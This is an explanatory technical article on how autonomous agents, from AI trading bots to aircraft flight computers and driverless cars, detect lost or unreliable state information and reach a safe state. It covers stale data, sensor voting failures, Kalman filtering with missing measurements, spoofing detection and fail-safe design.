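# Safe shutdown and fail-safe behaviour for autonomous agents that lose reliable state information

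## How an agent comes to act without knowing the true state

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions without waiting for a person to approve each one. Examples include a program that trades futures overnight, a driverless car, the automatic brakes of an airliner and a language model with access to a brokerage account. Each acts on an estimate of the current state that it makes from incoming data, such as how many contracts it holds, how fast it is moving or whether the wheels have touched the runway. This estimate can become unreliable when data are wrong, arrive too late or stop arriving, or when the agent sends a command and receives no report of the result. The study of safe shutdown and fail-safe behaviour concerns what the agent should do next. Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure leads it to a safe state, a condition that the system can reach and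 then remain in without unacceptable harm.

Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades, but it is new to ordinary investors. In May, the US retail broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account (Robinhood, 2026). *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in late September the broker began to offer ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for their own agents. The new agents can run strategies overnight. The comparison site Finder lists Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull as other firms that launched trading agents for retail customers this year, and finds that all five firms, including Robinhood, leave the risk of a bad decision with the customer. Its article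 also describes a bot named Lobstar Wilde that gave away about a quarter of a million dollars by mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* reports that several crypto and prediction-market exchanges, among them Kraken and Polymarket, have opened interfaces for agents too. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that agents may "act on incomplete or outdated information" and that customers may find them hard to stop in real time.

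### The control loop and the two kinds of state

Control engineering describes an agent as one part of a loop. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in a design. In its version of the loop, a controller sends commands to the process it controls and receives feedback about that process. The controller uses the feedback to form a model of the process, then uses the model to choose its next command. Actuators, such as a brake valve or a steering motor, carry out the commands, and sensors provide the feedback by measuring quantities such as speed, position and pressure.

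The controller bases its decisions on its model of the process, not on the process itself. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for the same method, gives the example of an airliner's brake control unit. The unit has to brake automatically after landing, so its model must include whether the aircraft has landed, which it can get from switches that respond to weight on the wheels. It also has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs wheel speeds and readings from an inertial unit, an instrument that measures the aircraft's motion. No sensor measures landing directly. The unit infers it from the switches, and the inference is wrong whenever their state doesn't match whether the aircraft is on the ground.

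A trading agent runs the same loop with software in place of hardware. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the functions an agent could use when the service covered only shares. Some serve as sensors by fetching positions, price quotes and order status, and others serve as actuators by placing or cancelling orders.

The authoritative state is the record or physical fact that settles what is true, such as the exchange's record of a position or the car's actual speed. The local state is the agent's copy or estimate of it. In normal operation the two agree closely enough that nobody needs to distinguish them. State loss occurs when the agent can no longer rely on its local state, because data are missing, stale or false, or because it does not know the result of its last action.

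Traders can query a database for the authoritative record of their state. A machine such as a car has no such record of its speed, so it can only take another reading from a different sensor, which may also be wrong. The traders' advantage is limited, however, because a query needs a working connection and the answer may come from a copy of the record.

Thomas cites four conditions for control from Ashby, an early theorist of cybernetics. The controller needs a goal, the power to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system. Losing state information is dangerous because it damages the last two but may leave the agent with a goal and the power to act on it.

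Some designs include "unknown" as a possible value in the agent's model. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes a train door controller in which the train is stopped, moving or "unknown", and a door is fully open, partly open, fully closed or "unknown". A trading program that stores its position as a single whole number cannot record that the position is unknown, so the stored value can remain 10 long after there is reason to trust it.

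### Trading terms

An order is an instruction to buy or sell, and a fill is the execution of all or part of an order. The contracts in the examples below are futures, which are standardised agreements to trade something at a later date at a price fixed now. A trader with a long position gains when the price rises, and a trader with a short position gains when it falls. Selling reduces a long position, and buying reduces a short one. A trader who holds neither is flat. Exposure is the amount a trader stands to gain or lose as prices move.

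A hedge is a position that offsets the risk of another, such as a short position in one oil contract against a long position in a similar one. Margin is the collateral that a trader posts against possible losses. If losses use up too much of it, the exchange or broker liquidates the position, which means closing it without the trader's instruction at whatever price the market offers. This can happen while the trader's software is disconnected or switched off.

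### Four kinds of state loss

**No data.** A trading agent's price feed stops, or its request for current positions returns an error. On an aircraft, the brake unit stops receiving the wheel-speed signal and can no longer use it to detect a skid. In both cases the last good value is still in memory, and software that does not check for missing data will keep using it.

**Stale data** were correct when sent but are now too old for the decision at hand. The acceptable age depends on the decision. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so a camera image half a second old shows a stationary obstacle ahead about 7 metres farther away than it is. That error matters a great deal for emergency braking but hardly at all for choosing a route.

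The trading example comes from an *FAQ* on the developer forum of Binance, a large crypto exchange, about the error message "Order does not exist". A request for an order's status reads from a stored copy of the exchange's records, which can lag behind. An agent that asks about an order it has just sent may get the reply that there is no such order, even though the exchange has received it, because the copy dates from before the order arrived.

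**False data** is data that was never correct. For example, a trading agent might reconnect after an interruption and receive the same notice of a 10-contract fill twice. If it counts both, its ledger will show 20 contracts while the exchange's record shows 10.

Thomas uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example of a machine acting without knowing its true state. When the lander deployed its legs during descent, as planned, the movement shook the footpads, and their sensors sent a momentary signal to the computer. The computer treated the signal as touchdown and shut down the descent engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the surface at about 80 km/h. Thomas stresses that no single component failed, since the sensors and software worked as specified, and that the fault lay in how the parts interacted.

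The opposite error occurred on a runway in South Carolina in 2008. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) describes how a tyre burst on a Learjet 60 and damaged sensors in the landing gear while the crew was trying to abandon the take-off. The computer then wrongly concluded that the aircraft was in flight, so it ignored the pilots' commands for reverse thrust and increased thrust instead. The crash destroyed the aircraft, though Thomas adds that many other factors played a part. Both computers needed to establish whether the vehicle was on the ground, and each did what would have been reasonable had its model been right.

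An agent can lose track of the true state when it takes an action that would change that state and receives no confirmation, even if its earlier data was accurate.

Binance's *General Info*, a guide for programmers, explains that the exchange's servers may return the same error code, 503, in situations that call for different responses. If the accompanying message is "Service Unavailable", the request has certainly failed, and the program may try again after a short wait, at first 200 milliseconds and then longer. A message beginning "Unknown error" means that the exchange accepted the request but the reply did not come in time, so the order may have gone through. Binance tells programmers not to treat this as a failure and to check the order's status before sending it again, since otherwise they may place it twice. Software that reads only the code cannot distinguish between these two cases.

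The rules can differ even within one company. Binance's *Response format* gives broader guidance, treating the outcome as uncertain after any status code in the 500s until a query settles it. Payment systems have the same difficulty. Flutterwave's *Handling Error Timeouts* explains that the payment company's system typically waits 28 seconds before it reports a timeout, and that the payment may still be in progress at that point. After a timeout, then, an action may have succeeded, failed or not yet finished.

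The *STPA Handbook* traces a remote drone pilot's command through a data packet, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite to a receiver on the drone. If the pilot orders a turn and the link then drops, the pilot does not know whether the command arrived before the break. The *STPA Handbook* states more generally that having control over something does not guarantee that it carries out every command.

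### A running example: ten contracts or none

An agent is trading futures through an exchange. Its local state and the exchange's record both show a long position of 10 contracts. The agent decides to close the position and sends the order "sell 10". The connection drops before any reply arrives.

Suppose for simplicity that the order, if it reached the exchange, filled at once and in full. The authoritative state is then that the agent holds 10 contracts if the order never arrived, and 0 if it did. Real orders may fill in part, which makes every number in between possible too.

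An order can also be delayed in transit and arrive after the agent has assumed it was lost. Some exchanges let the sender limit this delay. Binance, for example, rejects a request that reaches its servers more than a set period after the sender's timestamp, five seconds by default and sixty at most. This limit blocks very late orders, but the agent cannot use it to determine whether an order arrived in time.

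The agent can't tell from its own ledger whether the order went through. Some programs reduce the recorded position as soon as they send the order, so their ledger would now show 0, which is wrong if the order was lost. Others wait for confirmation of the fill, so their ledger would still show 10, which is wrong if the order went through. The price feed has probably gone down with the same connection, so along with the unknown order result, the agent has a possibly wrong position and increasingly stale prices.

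The agent, or whoever designed it, has several options:

- Carry on with the strategy, using whichever figure the ledger shows.
- Halt, which in trading means sending no new orders and leaving any existing position in place.
- Cancel every order that may still be waiting at the exchange.
- Send "sell 10" again, with a result that depends on whether the first order filled.
- Hand over to a person, or to a simpler program with a separate connection.

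An agent can combine some of these, and all but the first two require a working connection to someone. That may be a backup connection, or the original if it comes back.

### Why "switch it off" is not an answer in itself

Turning off an agent that has lost track of the world stops only the software. A car at motorway speed keeps moving when its driving computer shuts down, and an aircraft still has to be flown. In the example, if the sale did not go through, the 10 contracts stay on the exchange's record and keep gaining or losing money as the price changes, with nobody watching them.

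In STPA, a command can be unsafe because the controller gives it, because it comes too early or too late, or because it stops too soon or goes on too long. Not giving a command can also be unsafe. The *STPA Handbook* uses aircraft brakes as an example, where failing to apply them after landing is a hazard and so is applying them during a normal take-off. Whether braking is safe therefore depends on what the aircraft is doing. The same is true of switching off. The Mars Polar Lander was destroyed because its engines switched off in the air, although switching them off would have been correct on the ground.

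Retail brokers present the off switch more simply. Robinhood told customers at launch that they could pause trading at any time by tapping a button to disconnect the agent. The announcement did not cover shares the agent had already bought. That may not matter much to a customer with a few hundred dollars in an account set aside for the purpose, but it matters more if the position was half of a hedge. Suppose the 10 contracts in the example offset a short position elsewhere. If they were sold before the connection dropped, the short position is no longer protected, and the agent is not running to buy them back.

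## Detecting that state information has become unreliable

An agent can halt, hand over or close a position in response to state loss only if something has detected the loss. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that designers of driverless cars mostly deal with internal faults, such as a failed sensor, by having the car switch to a fallback. The car can switch only if its software has "observed or reliably inferred" the fault. Detecting a fault is fairly easy when data stop arriving but much harder when the data are false, because a false reading can have the right format and a recent timestamp.

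Engineers use several tests, and each catches only some kinds of state loss.

| Test | What it compares | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum age | The age of the data with a limit | Stale data, and missing data once the last value passes the limit | False data with a recent timestamp |
| Heartbeat and watchdog | The time since the last regular signal with a limit | A silent source or a broken connection | Old or false values from a source that still sends its signal |
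| Sequence numbers | Each message's number with the previous one | Lost, repeated and reordered messages | Loss of the latest message, and false content |
| Two independent sources | One reading with another | False or frozen data from one source | Errors common to both, and which source is wrong |
| Two-out-of-three voting | Three readings with one another | One bad reading, and its source | Two sources wrong in the same way |
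| Residual | A measurement with a prediction | Sudden errors, and frozen values while the true state changes | Slow drift |

None of these tests can determine the result of an order whose reply never arrived, so the agent still has to query the exchange's record.

### Timestamps and maximum age

The simplest test subtracts a message's timestamp from the current time and rejects the message if it is too old. The timestamp has to come from the source. If the receiving program stamps messages on arrival, a quote that spent eight seconds in a queue will look new. So will a stored price that a relay sends out with a fresh timestamp. The source's and agent's clocks also have to agree. If the agent's clock is two seconds slow, every message appears two seconds younger than it is.

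The maximum acceptable age of state data depends on how fast the measured quantity changes and how much error the decision can tolerate. For a vehicle, the position error is roughly its speed multiplied by the age of the data. At 50 km/h, the error reaches one metre when the data is about 70 milliseconds old.

Prices have no known direction of travel, so traders usually model them as a random walk, in which the changes in separate intervals are independent. The variances of independent changes add up. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of a change, therefore grows with the square root of time. Suppose that a market trades around the clock and that its volatility, the standard deviation of its price changes, is 2% a day. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the uncertainty of a price that is t minutes old is

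2% × √(t/1440).

A trader who can tolerate an error of 0.5%, and wants the true price to lie within that range about 95% of the time, needs two standard deviations to fit inside it:

2 × 2% × √(t/1440) = 0.5%

√(t/1440) = 0.125

t = 1440 × 0.125² = 22.5 minutes.

Because the last step squares the tolerance, halving it from 0.5% to 0.25% cuts the limit to a quarter, or 5.6 minutes. The limit also depends on what "a day" means. If the 2% builds up over the six and a half hours of a US share-trading session, a 0.5% tolerance allows about six minutes.

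The calculation assumes that the market is as calm during an outage as it is on average, which is doubtful. When prices move sharply, traders send more orders and exchanges publish more updates, and the extra load can delay or break a feed. Suppose, for illustration, that daily volatility is 2% for 95% of the time and 10% for the rest, and that the feed is 20 times as likely to fail in a turbulent hour as in a calm one. Slightly more than half of all outages then fall in turbulent periods. After 22.5 minutes without data, the price will have moved by more than 0.5% in about 38% of outages, compared with the 5% that the trader planned for. If failures were unrelated to volatility, the figure would be about 8%.

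The agent cannot measure volatility during the outage, because it needs the missing prices to do so. It can use an age limit suited to a turbulent day, which is 54 seconds at 10% volatility, but it will then reject many usable prices when the market is calm. This limit still does not protect against a jump, because the square-root rule assumes many small movements, and an announcement can move a price by several per cent within a second of the last quote. Lending programs on blockchains, which value collateral from outside price feeds, have the same difficulty in choosing an age limit.

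A recorded position, by contrast, becomes outdated only when an event changes it. If the agent has no open orders and nobody else trades in the account, a position it read three hours ago is still correct unless the exchange has liquidated it. Once the agent has sent "sell 10", a figure from one second earlier may be wrong by the whole position. A program that tracks positions should therefore check whether anything could have changed the position since the last reading, and give that more weight than the reading's age.

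### Heartbeats, watchdogs and timeouts

A quiet market and a dead price feed can look the same, since neither produces new prices. To distinguish them, many feeds send a heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals even when there is nothing to report. A watchdog is an independent timer that starts a set response when an expected signal, such as a heartbeat, fails to arrive. It must be independent because a watchdog inside the agent's own program stops when the program crashes. In many machines, the watchdog is a separate circuit that counts down, and the control software has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the software hangs, the circuit restarts the processor or cuts power to a motor.

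A heartbeat is only evidence about the component that sends it. If one process sends heartbeats and another reads prices, the second can hang while the heartbeats continue. Designers can reduce this risk by sending the heartbeat only after a full cycle of real work, or by including the time of the latest price in it.

If a feed should send a heartbeat every second and the agent has received none for three seconds, the source may have crashed, the connection may have broken, or the heartbeats may be delayed behind other traffic. The agent has received nothing in each case, so it cannot tell a slow source from a dead one from what it has received. A longer wait makes slowness a less likely explanation, but can rule it out only if there is a guaranteed maximum delay. A machine's designer can often establish that maximum for a wire between two components, but the public internet has none. An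 exchange that refuses old requests, as Binance does, gives a partial guarantee, but there is still no limit on how long its reply may take.

Treating a slow source as dead can be worse than waiting. Suppose the agent in the running example assumes after three seconds that its "sell 10" order was lost and sends it again. If the first order was only delayed, both will execute and leave the agent short 10 contracts. A backup program that takes over after a timeout may likewise end up trading the same account as an original that never stopped. After a timeout, it is safer for the agent to record the state as "unknown" and then check it.

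### Gaps in sequence numbers

Many data feeds number their messages. If message 1042 is followed by 1045, the agent can detect that it missed two, even though the connection appears healthy and the latest message is only milliseconds old. This matters most for feeds that send changes instead of complete values. For example, an exchange may publish its full list of waiting orders once and then send only additions and removals. If the agent misses one removal, its copy stays wrong through every later update until it requests a new full copy.

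An agent can also use the numbers to detect repeated messages. If it receives the same fill notice twice after reconnecting, it can discard the second copy because both carry the same number.

An agent can detect a gap in sequence numbers only when a later message arrives. If it loses the last message before a quiet period, it may not notice for minutes. Feeds can address this by including the latest sequence number in each heartbeat. Sequence numbers cannot be used to detect a wrong price, because a correctly numbered message can still contain a false value. The sender may also reset the count when it restarts, and the agent has to distinguish this from a very large gap or a repeated message.

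### Comparing independent sources

Detecting false content requires a second source of information. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) compares a car's satellite position with the movement measured by sensors inside the car. It aims to detect spoofing, in which an attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals to make the receiver report a false position. The alarm threshold is the largest difference between the two sources in recordings without any attack. The paper tests the detector on the same kind of recordings with simulated attacks added.

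Two sensor readings can be compared reliably only if they describe the same moment. If a camera image is 100 milliseconds older than the radar reading beside it, a car at 50 km/h has moved 1.4 metres in between, and the comparison will show a disagreement even though both sensors are working. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, describes how timing interference in the software that combines sensor data can also destabilise a vehicle's path when the delays break the control design's assumptions.

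When two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Software that combines the data can make a faulty sensor harder to notice. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that methods for combining camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data often give less weight to degraded inputs, which keeps the car driving well but does not reveal which sensor has failed or why. The car then depends on fewer working sensors than its designers intended, possibly without any alarm.

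### Two-out-of-three voting

With three sensors, a system can reject the one that disagrees with the other two. This works well when failures are independent. If each sensor has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given flight, the chance that at least two fail is about three in a million. But if 5% of failures come from a shared cause that disables more than one sensor, such as ice, a maintenance error or a software fault, the chance of losing the majority rises to about 50 in a million. A fourth sensor of the same type would do little to reduce that chance.

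An Airbus A321 that left Bilbao in November 2014 with 109 people on board lost its majority of working sensors in this way. Three sensors measured its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large the wing stalls, so the flight computers lower the nose when the measured angle passes a limit. *Interim Report* (2015), by the German air accident investigators (BFU), describes how two of the sensors froze at around 4.5 degrees about eight minutes after take-off. The limit falls as the aircraft flies faster, and it had dropped to 4.2 degrees by the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, so the computers lowered the nose. The aircraft reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet a minute before the captain levelled it off, and he then had to hold the stick back to keep it level.

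The computers rejected any sensor whose reading was too far from the average of all three. When two sensors agree, the third is twice as far from that average as they are. For example, if the two frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees and the working one reads 1.5, the average is 3.5, which is 1 degree from the frozen sensors and 2 degrees from the working one. The sensor that disagrees therefore reaches the threshold first, whether it is right or wrong. About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected the only correct sensor.

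The vote did not start the dive, because the computers used only the first two sensors to control the aircraft as long as neither was rejected, and used the third only as a check. But rejecting the third sensor misled the search for the fault, because the aircraft's fault message named that sensor. The crew switched off its data unit on the advice of technicians on the ground, with no effect. The technicians then looked at the sensor readings and suggested that the other two sensors had frozen. When the crew switched off the data unit for one of those two, 55 minutes after the dive began, they no longer had to hold the stick back.

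Both sensors had shown constant values for more than six minutes before the dive, while the aircraft was climbing. A test for readings that stay constant for unusually long might have raised an alarm in that time. Designing such a test requires data on how often healthy sensors give constant readings, but the only analyses the BFU had used different methods. EASA (2014), a directive from the European aviation regulator, warns that if two or three probes block at the same angle, pilots may be unable to counter the dive even with the stick fully back.

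Sensors can fail together for an ordinary reason. In 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the French investigation, water from a single rinsing had frozen in two of the angle-of-attack sensors and blocked them, and the crew did not know.

Voting can also fail when only one source is faulty. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, one of an Airbus A330's three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian investigators (ATSB), reports that two minutes later the flight computers pitched the aircraft down in response to angle-of-attack spikes, and that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, a blog post that quotes the investigation, explains that the computers'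 algorithm could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. The fault had led to a pitch-down command only once in more than 28 million flight hours, which helps explain why testing had not found it. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*.

Comparing sensors can sometimes reveal a fault even when the same cause affects all of them. In another case, the ATSB found that blocked drain holes had corrupted all three of an aircraft's airspeed systems at various times during the take-off and climb. The crew did not notice the errors, but the aircraft's computers detected them, disconnected the autopilot and raised several alerts. Detection was probably possible because the errors did not match at every moment. Ice in the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 had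 a similar effect in 2009. Sensors that fail with the same value at the same time are more dangerous because comparing them does not reveal the fault.

Attackers can create this case on purpose. A group of drones might compare satellite positions to see whether one has strayed, but a spoofer that shifts all the reported positions equally leaves the distances between them unchanged. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) looks for small differences in the signals at each drone, which arise because the false signals come from a nearby transmitter rather than satellites. In its simulations, a statistical measure of the evidence falls with the square of the transmitter's distance and rises with the fourth power of the swarm's size, so a swarm 300 metres across gives about 123 times as much evidence as one 90 metres across. A distant attacker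 can therefore go undetected by a small swarm.

### Predicting through gaps in the data

When a measurement goes missing, a controller can estimate the state from earlier measurements and a model of the system. The standard method is the Kalman filter, an algorithm from 1960 that keeps an estimate of the state and the variance (average squared value) of its error. For a single quantity, the filter first predicts the next state. If the system multiplies its state by a at each step and adds random noise with variance q, an error variance of P becomes a²P + q. When a measurement arrives, the filter moves its estimate a fraction P/(P + r) of the way towards it and reduces the variance. Here P is the variance after the prediction and r is the variance of the measurement's noise, so the correction is large when the estimate is poor and the measurement is good. If no measurement arrives, the filter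 skips the correction and keeps the unreduced variance.

When a equals 1, each missed measurement adds q to the variance. This is the random walk behind the 22.5-minute limit. When a is above 1, the system is unstable, meaning it moves further from its starting point by itself, as a pole does when it starts to topple. An error in the estimate grows at the same rate, so at a = 1.2, ten missed measurements multiply the error by about six.

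In 2004, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, worked out how often measurements must arrive to keep such a filter under control. In their model each measurement arrives with probability λ, independently of the others. For a single quantity with a above 1, the average error variance stays bounded only if

λ > 1 − 1/a².

For a = 1.2 the threshold is about 31%. Censi (2009) gives a short proof of the formula in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*. The probability of exactly j misses since the last measurement is λ(1 − λ)^j, and over those misses the variance grows roughly by a factor of a^(2j). The average variance is therefore a sum of terms proportional to [(1 − λ)a²]^j, which is finite only if (1 − λ)a² is less than 1. Rearranging this condition gives the threshold. Below the threshold, the variance grows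 faster with the length of a gap than the probability of such a gap falls.

An estimate can be too uncertain to use even when the share of measurements arriving is above the threshold. Sinopoli and colleagues show that the average variance of the prediction is at least q/(1 − (1 − λ)a²). With a = 1.2, this bound is 3.6 times q when half of the measurements arrive and 48 times q when 32% do. This threshold is for a filter that adjusts its correction to the gaps. For a simpler filter that always moves its estimate halfway towards the measurement, their formula gives a higher threshold of about 41%.

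The theorem assumes that the system is linear, its noise follows a normal distribution, and the designer knows a, q and r. The filter must also have a record of which measurements arrived, and those measurements must be genuine, with only ordinary noise. The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that losses are independent of one another and of the state. Real outages often come in long runs, which make a given loss rate more harmful. Sinopoli and colleagues acknowledge both problems and give the example of a fleeing target near the edge of a sensor network, whose position affects whether the sensors can detect it. The same assumption fails for a price feed that stops working when the price moves sharply.

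For systems with several interacting quantities, Sinopoli and colleagues could in general give only upper and lower limits for the threshold. Mo and Sinopoli later computed the exact value for a wide class of such systems in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010).

Censi questions whether the threshold should be called critical. If the designer cares about the average size of the error and not its square, the requirement falls to 1 − 1/a, or about 17% for a = 1.2. Between 17% and 31%, the average error is finite but the average squared error is infinite, because squaring gives heavy weight to rare, very long gaps. Some other ways of averaging give no threshold. A designer should therefore not treat 31% as a line between safe and unsafe operation. For a machine that crashes once its error passes two metres, the probability of a gap long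 enough to cause a crash is more useful.

A limit on the variance can serve as a maximum age that adapts to the system. The controller stops relying on its estimate when the variance passes the limit, however many measurements it has missed. But the variance in a standard Kalman filter depends on which measurements arrive, not on their values, so a steady stream of false readings produces the same small variance as true ones.

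### Residuals and slow drift

Engineers detect false readings by looking at the residual, the measurement minus the prediction. If a car's last position and speed imply that it has moved 14 metres but the satellite receiver shows 20, the residual is 6 metres. Dividing the residual by its expected standard deviation, which the Kalman filter supplies, shows whether 6 metres is ordinary noise or a likely fault.

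Residuals reveal sudden errors well, but they reveal a frozen sensor only when the true value changes. A speed sensor stuck at 50 km/h produces no unusual residual while the car stays at that speed. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a dataset of faults in drones' estimates of their own state, cites earlier work that identifies stuck and drifting sensors as particularly hard to detect.

Drift is difficult to detect because the filter's estimate moves with it, which keeps the residual small. Suppose that an attacker shifts a car's reported position by a further 10 centimetres with each reading, that the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each reading, and that the alarm sounds at a residual of 3 metres. Without noise or other sensors, the residual settles at half a metre and the alarm never sounds. After 100 readings, the estimate is more than 9 metres off.

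A test that adds up residuals over time can catch this attack, since ordinary noise should average out to zero. If the detector subtracts an allowance of 20 centimetres from each residual and keeps a running total that never falls below zero, the total passes 3 metres at the seventeenth reading, when the reported position is 1.7 metres off. A slower attacker who keeps each residual below the allowance will still escape detection. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises earlier detectors for using the residual directly, without separating its size from how fast it changes and whether that change is speeding up. It also cites studies reporting that spoofing that imitates plausible vehicle motion can deceive systems that combine several sensors.

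Another defence is to authenticate the signal so that the receiver can verify who sent it. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which covers small drones, lists authentication as a defence against all types of spoofing that needs little extra computation but depends on outside infrastructure and has limited civilian availability. Authentication also does not prevent an attacker from blocking the genuine signal.

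### False alarms and missed failures

Raising an alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. If a car checks one residual ten times a second, or 864,000 times a day, and the noise is independent and normally distributed, a threshold of three standard deviations would cause about 2,300 false alarms a day. A threshold of five would cause about one every two days, but a fault would have to produce an error two-thirds larger to reach it. Real noise has more extreme values than this model, so false alarms are usually more frequent.

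Requiring three consecutive readings above three standard deviations cuts false alarms to about one every two months. It also delays detection by a fifth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres. The rule misses isolated spikes, so it would raise no alarm if a sensor failed like the one on Qantas flight 72 and each spike lasted a single reading.

Real faults can be so rare that most of the alarms from even a good detector are false. If one heartbeat in 100,000 arrives late enough to trigger a timeout, a feed that sends one every second will cause almost one false alarm a day. If the feed fails once a year, it will cause more than 300 false alarms for each real failure. People who receive these alarms will learn to ignore them, and responding automatically to each one could do more harm than the failure itself.

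The choice of clean data also matters. A threshold set at the largest error in clean recordings, as in the 2025 work on satellite spoofing, gives no false alarms on those recordings. Adding more recordings can raise this threshold but never lower it, so the detector can become less sensitive. Detectors that learn a full model of normal driving can flag safe but unusual driving as an attack. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses one because it can catch previously unseen attacks, but acknowledges that an accurate model of normal behaviour is hard to build.

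Engineers also have few examples of real faults to test against. Possenti and colleagues note that most models for diagnosing sensor faults are trained on datasets dominated by bad weather, with few hardware or software faults. They have released 94 routines that add artificial faults to camera, lidar and radar recordings, at four severity levels and with a label on each frame. This makes detectors easier to compare, though success against simulated faults is weaker evidence than success against real ones.

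A designer can set different thresholds for different responses. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an autonomous racing car with a lower threshold for degraded operation and a higher one for critical faults. The car treats satellite positioning and lidar as backups for each other, so an anomaly in one alone does not trigger an emergency intervention. The higher threshold makes sense because an emergency stop at racing speed is itself dangerous, while slowing down for a false alarm loses only a little time. Similarly, a trading agent could respond to weak evidence that its state information is unreliable by opening no new positions, but require much stronger evidence before selling everything.

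The evidence may also stay inconclusive for some time. Zheng and colleagues describe planners that keep more than one possibility open. In their example, a car might treat another driver's lane change as certain only once its estimated probability passes 95%. Until then, the planner chooses a path that leaves room for the other driver to change lanes or not. This works only if the probabilities are reliable and some path is safe in either case.

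## Safe states and how machines stop

Agents usually stop when they have evidence that their state information is unreliable. This assumes that a stopped machine is safe, which is true only of some machines. For an agent that has lost track of the world, a state is safe only if the agent can reach it from its current state, can do so with the information it still has, and can remain there without further action.

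Railway signals are designed to show "danger" when they fail. A semaphore, the older kind of signal with a moving arm, shows "clear" only while a wire pulls the arm up. If the wire breaks, gravity returns the arm to "danger" from any position. This requires no information, and gravity is always available. Train detection works on the same principle. A small current runs through the rails and holds up a relay, an electrically operated switch. When a train's wheels short-circuit the rails, the relay drops and the signal turns red. A broken rail, a cut cable or a flat battery has the same effect.

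Even here, the signal's safe state protects the train only if the train can stop in time. An express cannot stop for a signal that changes to danger 50 metres ahead, so railways place a warning signal at least a braking distance before the stop signal.

### Fail-safe, fail-stop and fail-operational

The railway signal is fail-safe because its failure leads to a safe state. Fail-stop is a narrower term from computing. A fail-stop component produces no more output once it has failed, and other components can detect that it has stopped. Such a stop may not be safe. A flight computer that shuts down cleanly is fail-stop, but the aircraft needs another computer to take over.

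A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, perhaps at reduced capability. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, an example from Zheng and colleagues, has redundant braking and steering so that the car stays controllable when a component fails. Such redundancy adds cost and weight, and the logic that switches control from one unit to the other can also fail.

The US standards institute NIST describes a known safe state as one that is "pre-determined". The designer therefore chooses it before the failure, without knowing where the machine will be when it fails. This is harmless for a railway signal, whose surroundings never change, but choosing in advance can go wrong for other machines, as three examples show.

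An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely until it reaches a runway, which may be an hour away, and getting there requires reliable data on height, speed and position. Its flight controls therefore have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault.

A walking robot can stop at once by cutting power to its joints, but it then falls over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, concludes that no response is safe for every machine, because stopping can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching something.

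A car can easily stop on a level crossing and will stay there without further action, but a train may be coming. Braking ten metres earlier would have been safe. To stop in a safe place, the car needs accurate position data, which may be the information it has lost. Stopping in an ordinary traffic lane, as many of Waymo's driverless taxis did in San Francisco in December 2025, is a milder form of the same problem, as is halting a trading program with positions still open.

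### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the stopped state that a car seeks when it cannot continue is called the minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the industry document SAE J3016 defines this only as a "stable stopped" condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest available, and safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

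*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) asks designers to define a strategy for each machine and its surroundings instead of assuming that the machine should stop. A submersible that has sunk below its permitted depth should rise. A car caught in extreme weather cannot escape it, so it needs some other way to reduce the risk. A satellite that has lost power or orientation goes into a "safe mode", in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and listens for commands. The satellite has to keep up these simple behaviours, so safe mode relies on a few sensors and actuators still working. An underwater robot can use a similar mode, but must also avoid endangering other vessels.

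Hawkins and colleagues also observe that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not those who bear it. For a driverless car, engineers judge whether the risk to passengers and other road users is acceptable.

Zheng and colleagues give a formal definition of a fail-safe policy, meaning a rule that selects the machine's commands after a fault. Let x_k be the machine's state at step k. Let S be the set of states that satisfy the safety constraints, such as not colliding, and let M be the minimal-risk set, a part of S. A policy is fail-safe if there is a finite number of steps K such that

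x_k is in S for every k from 0 to K, and

x_k is in M for every k from K onwards.

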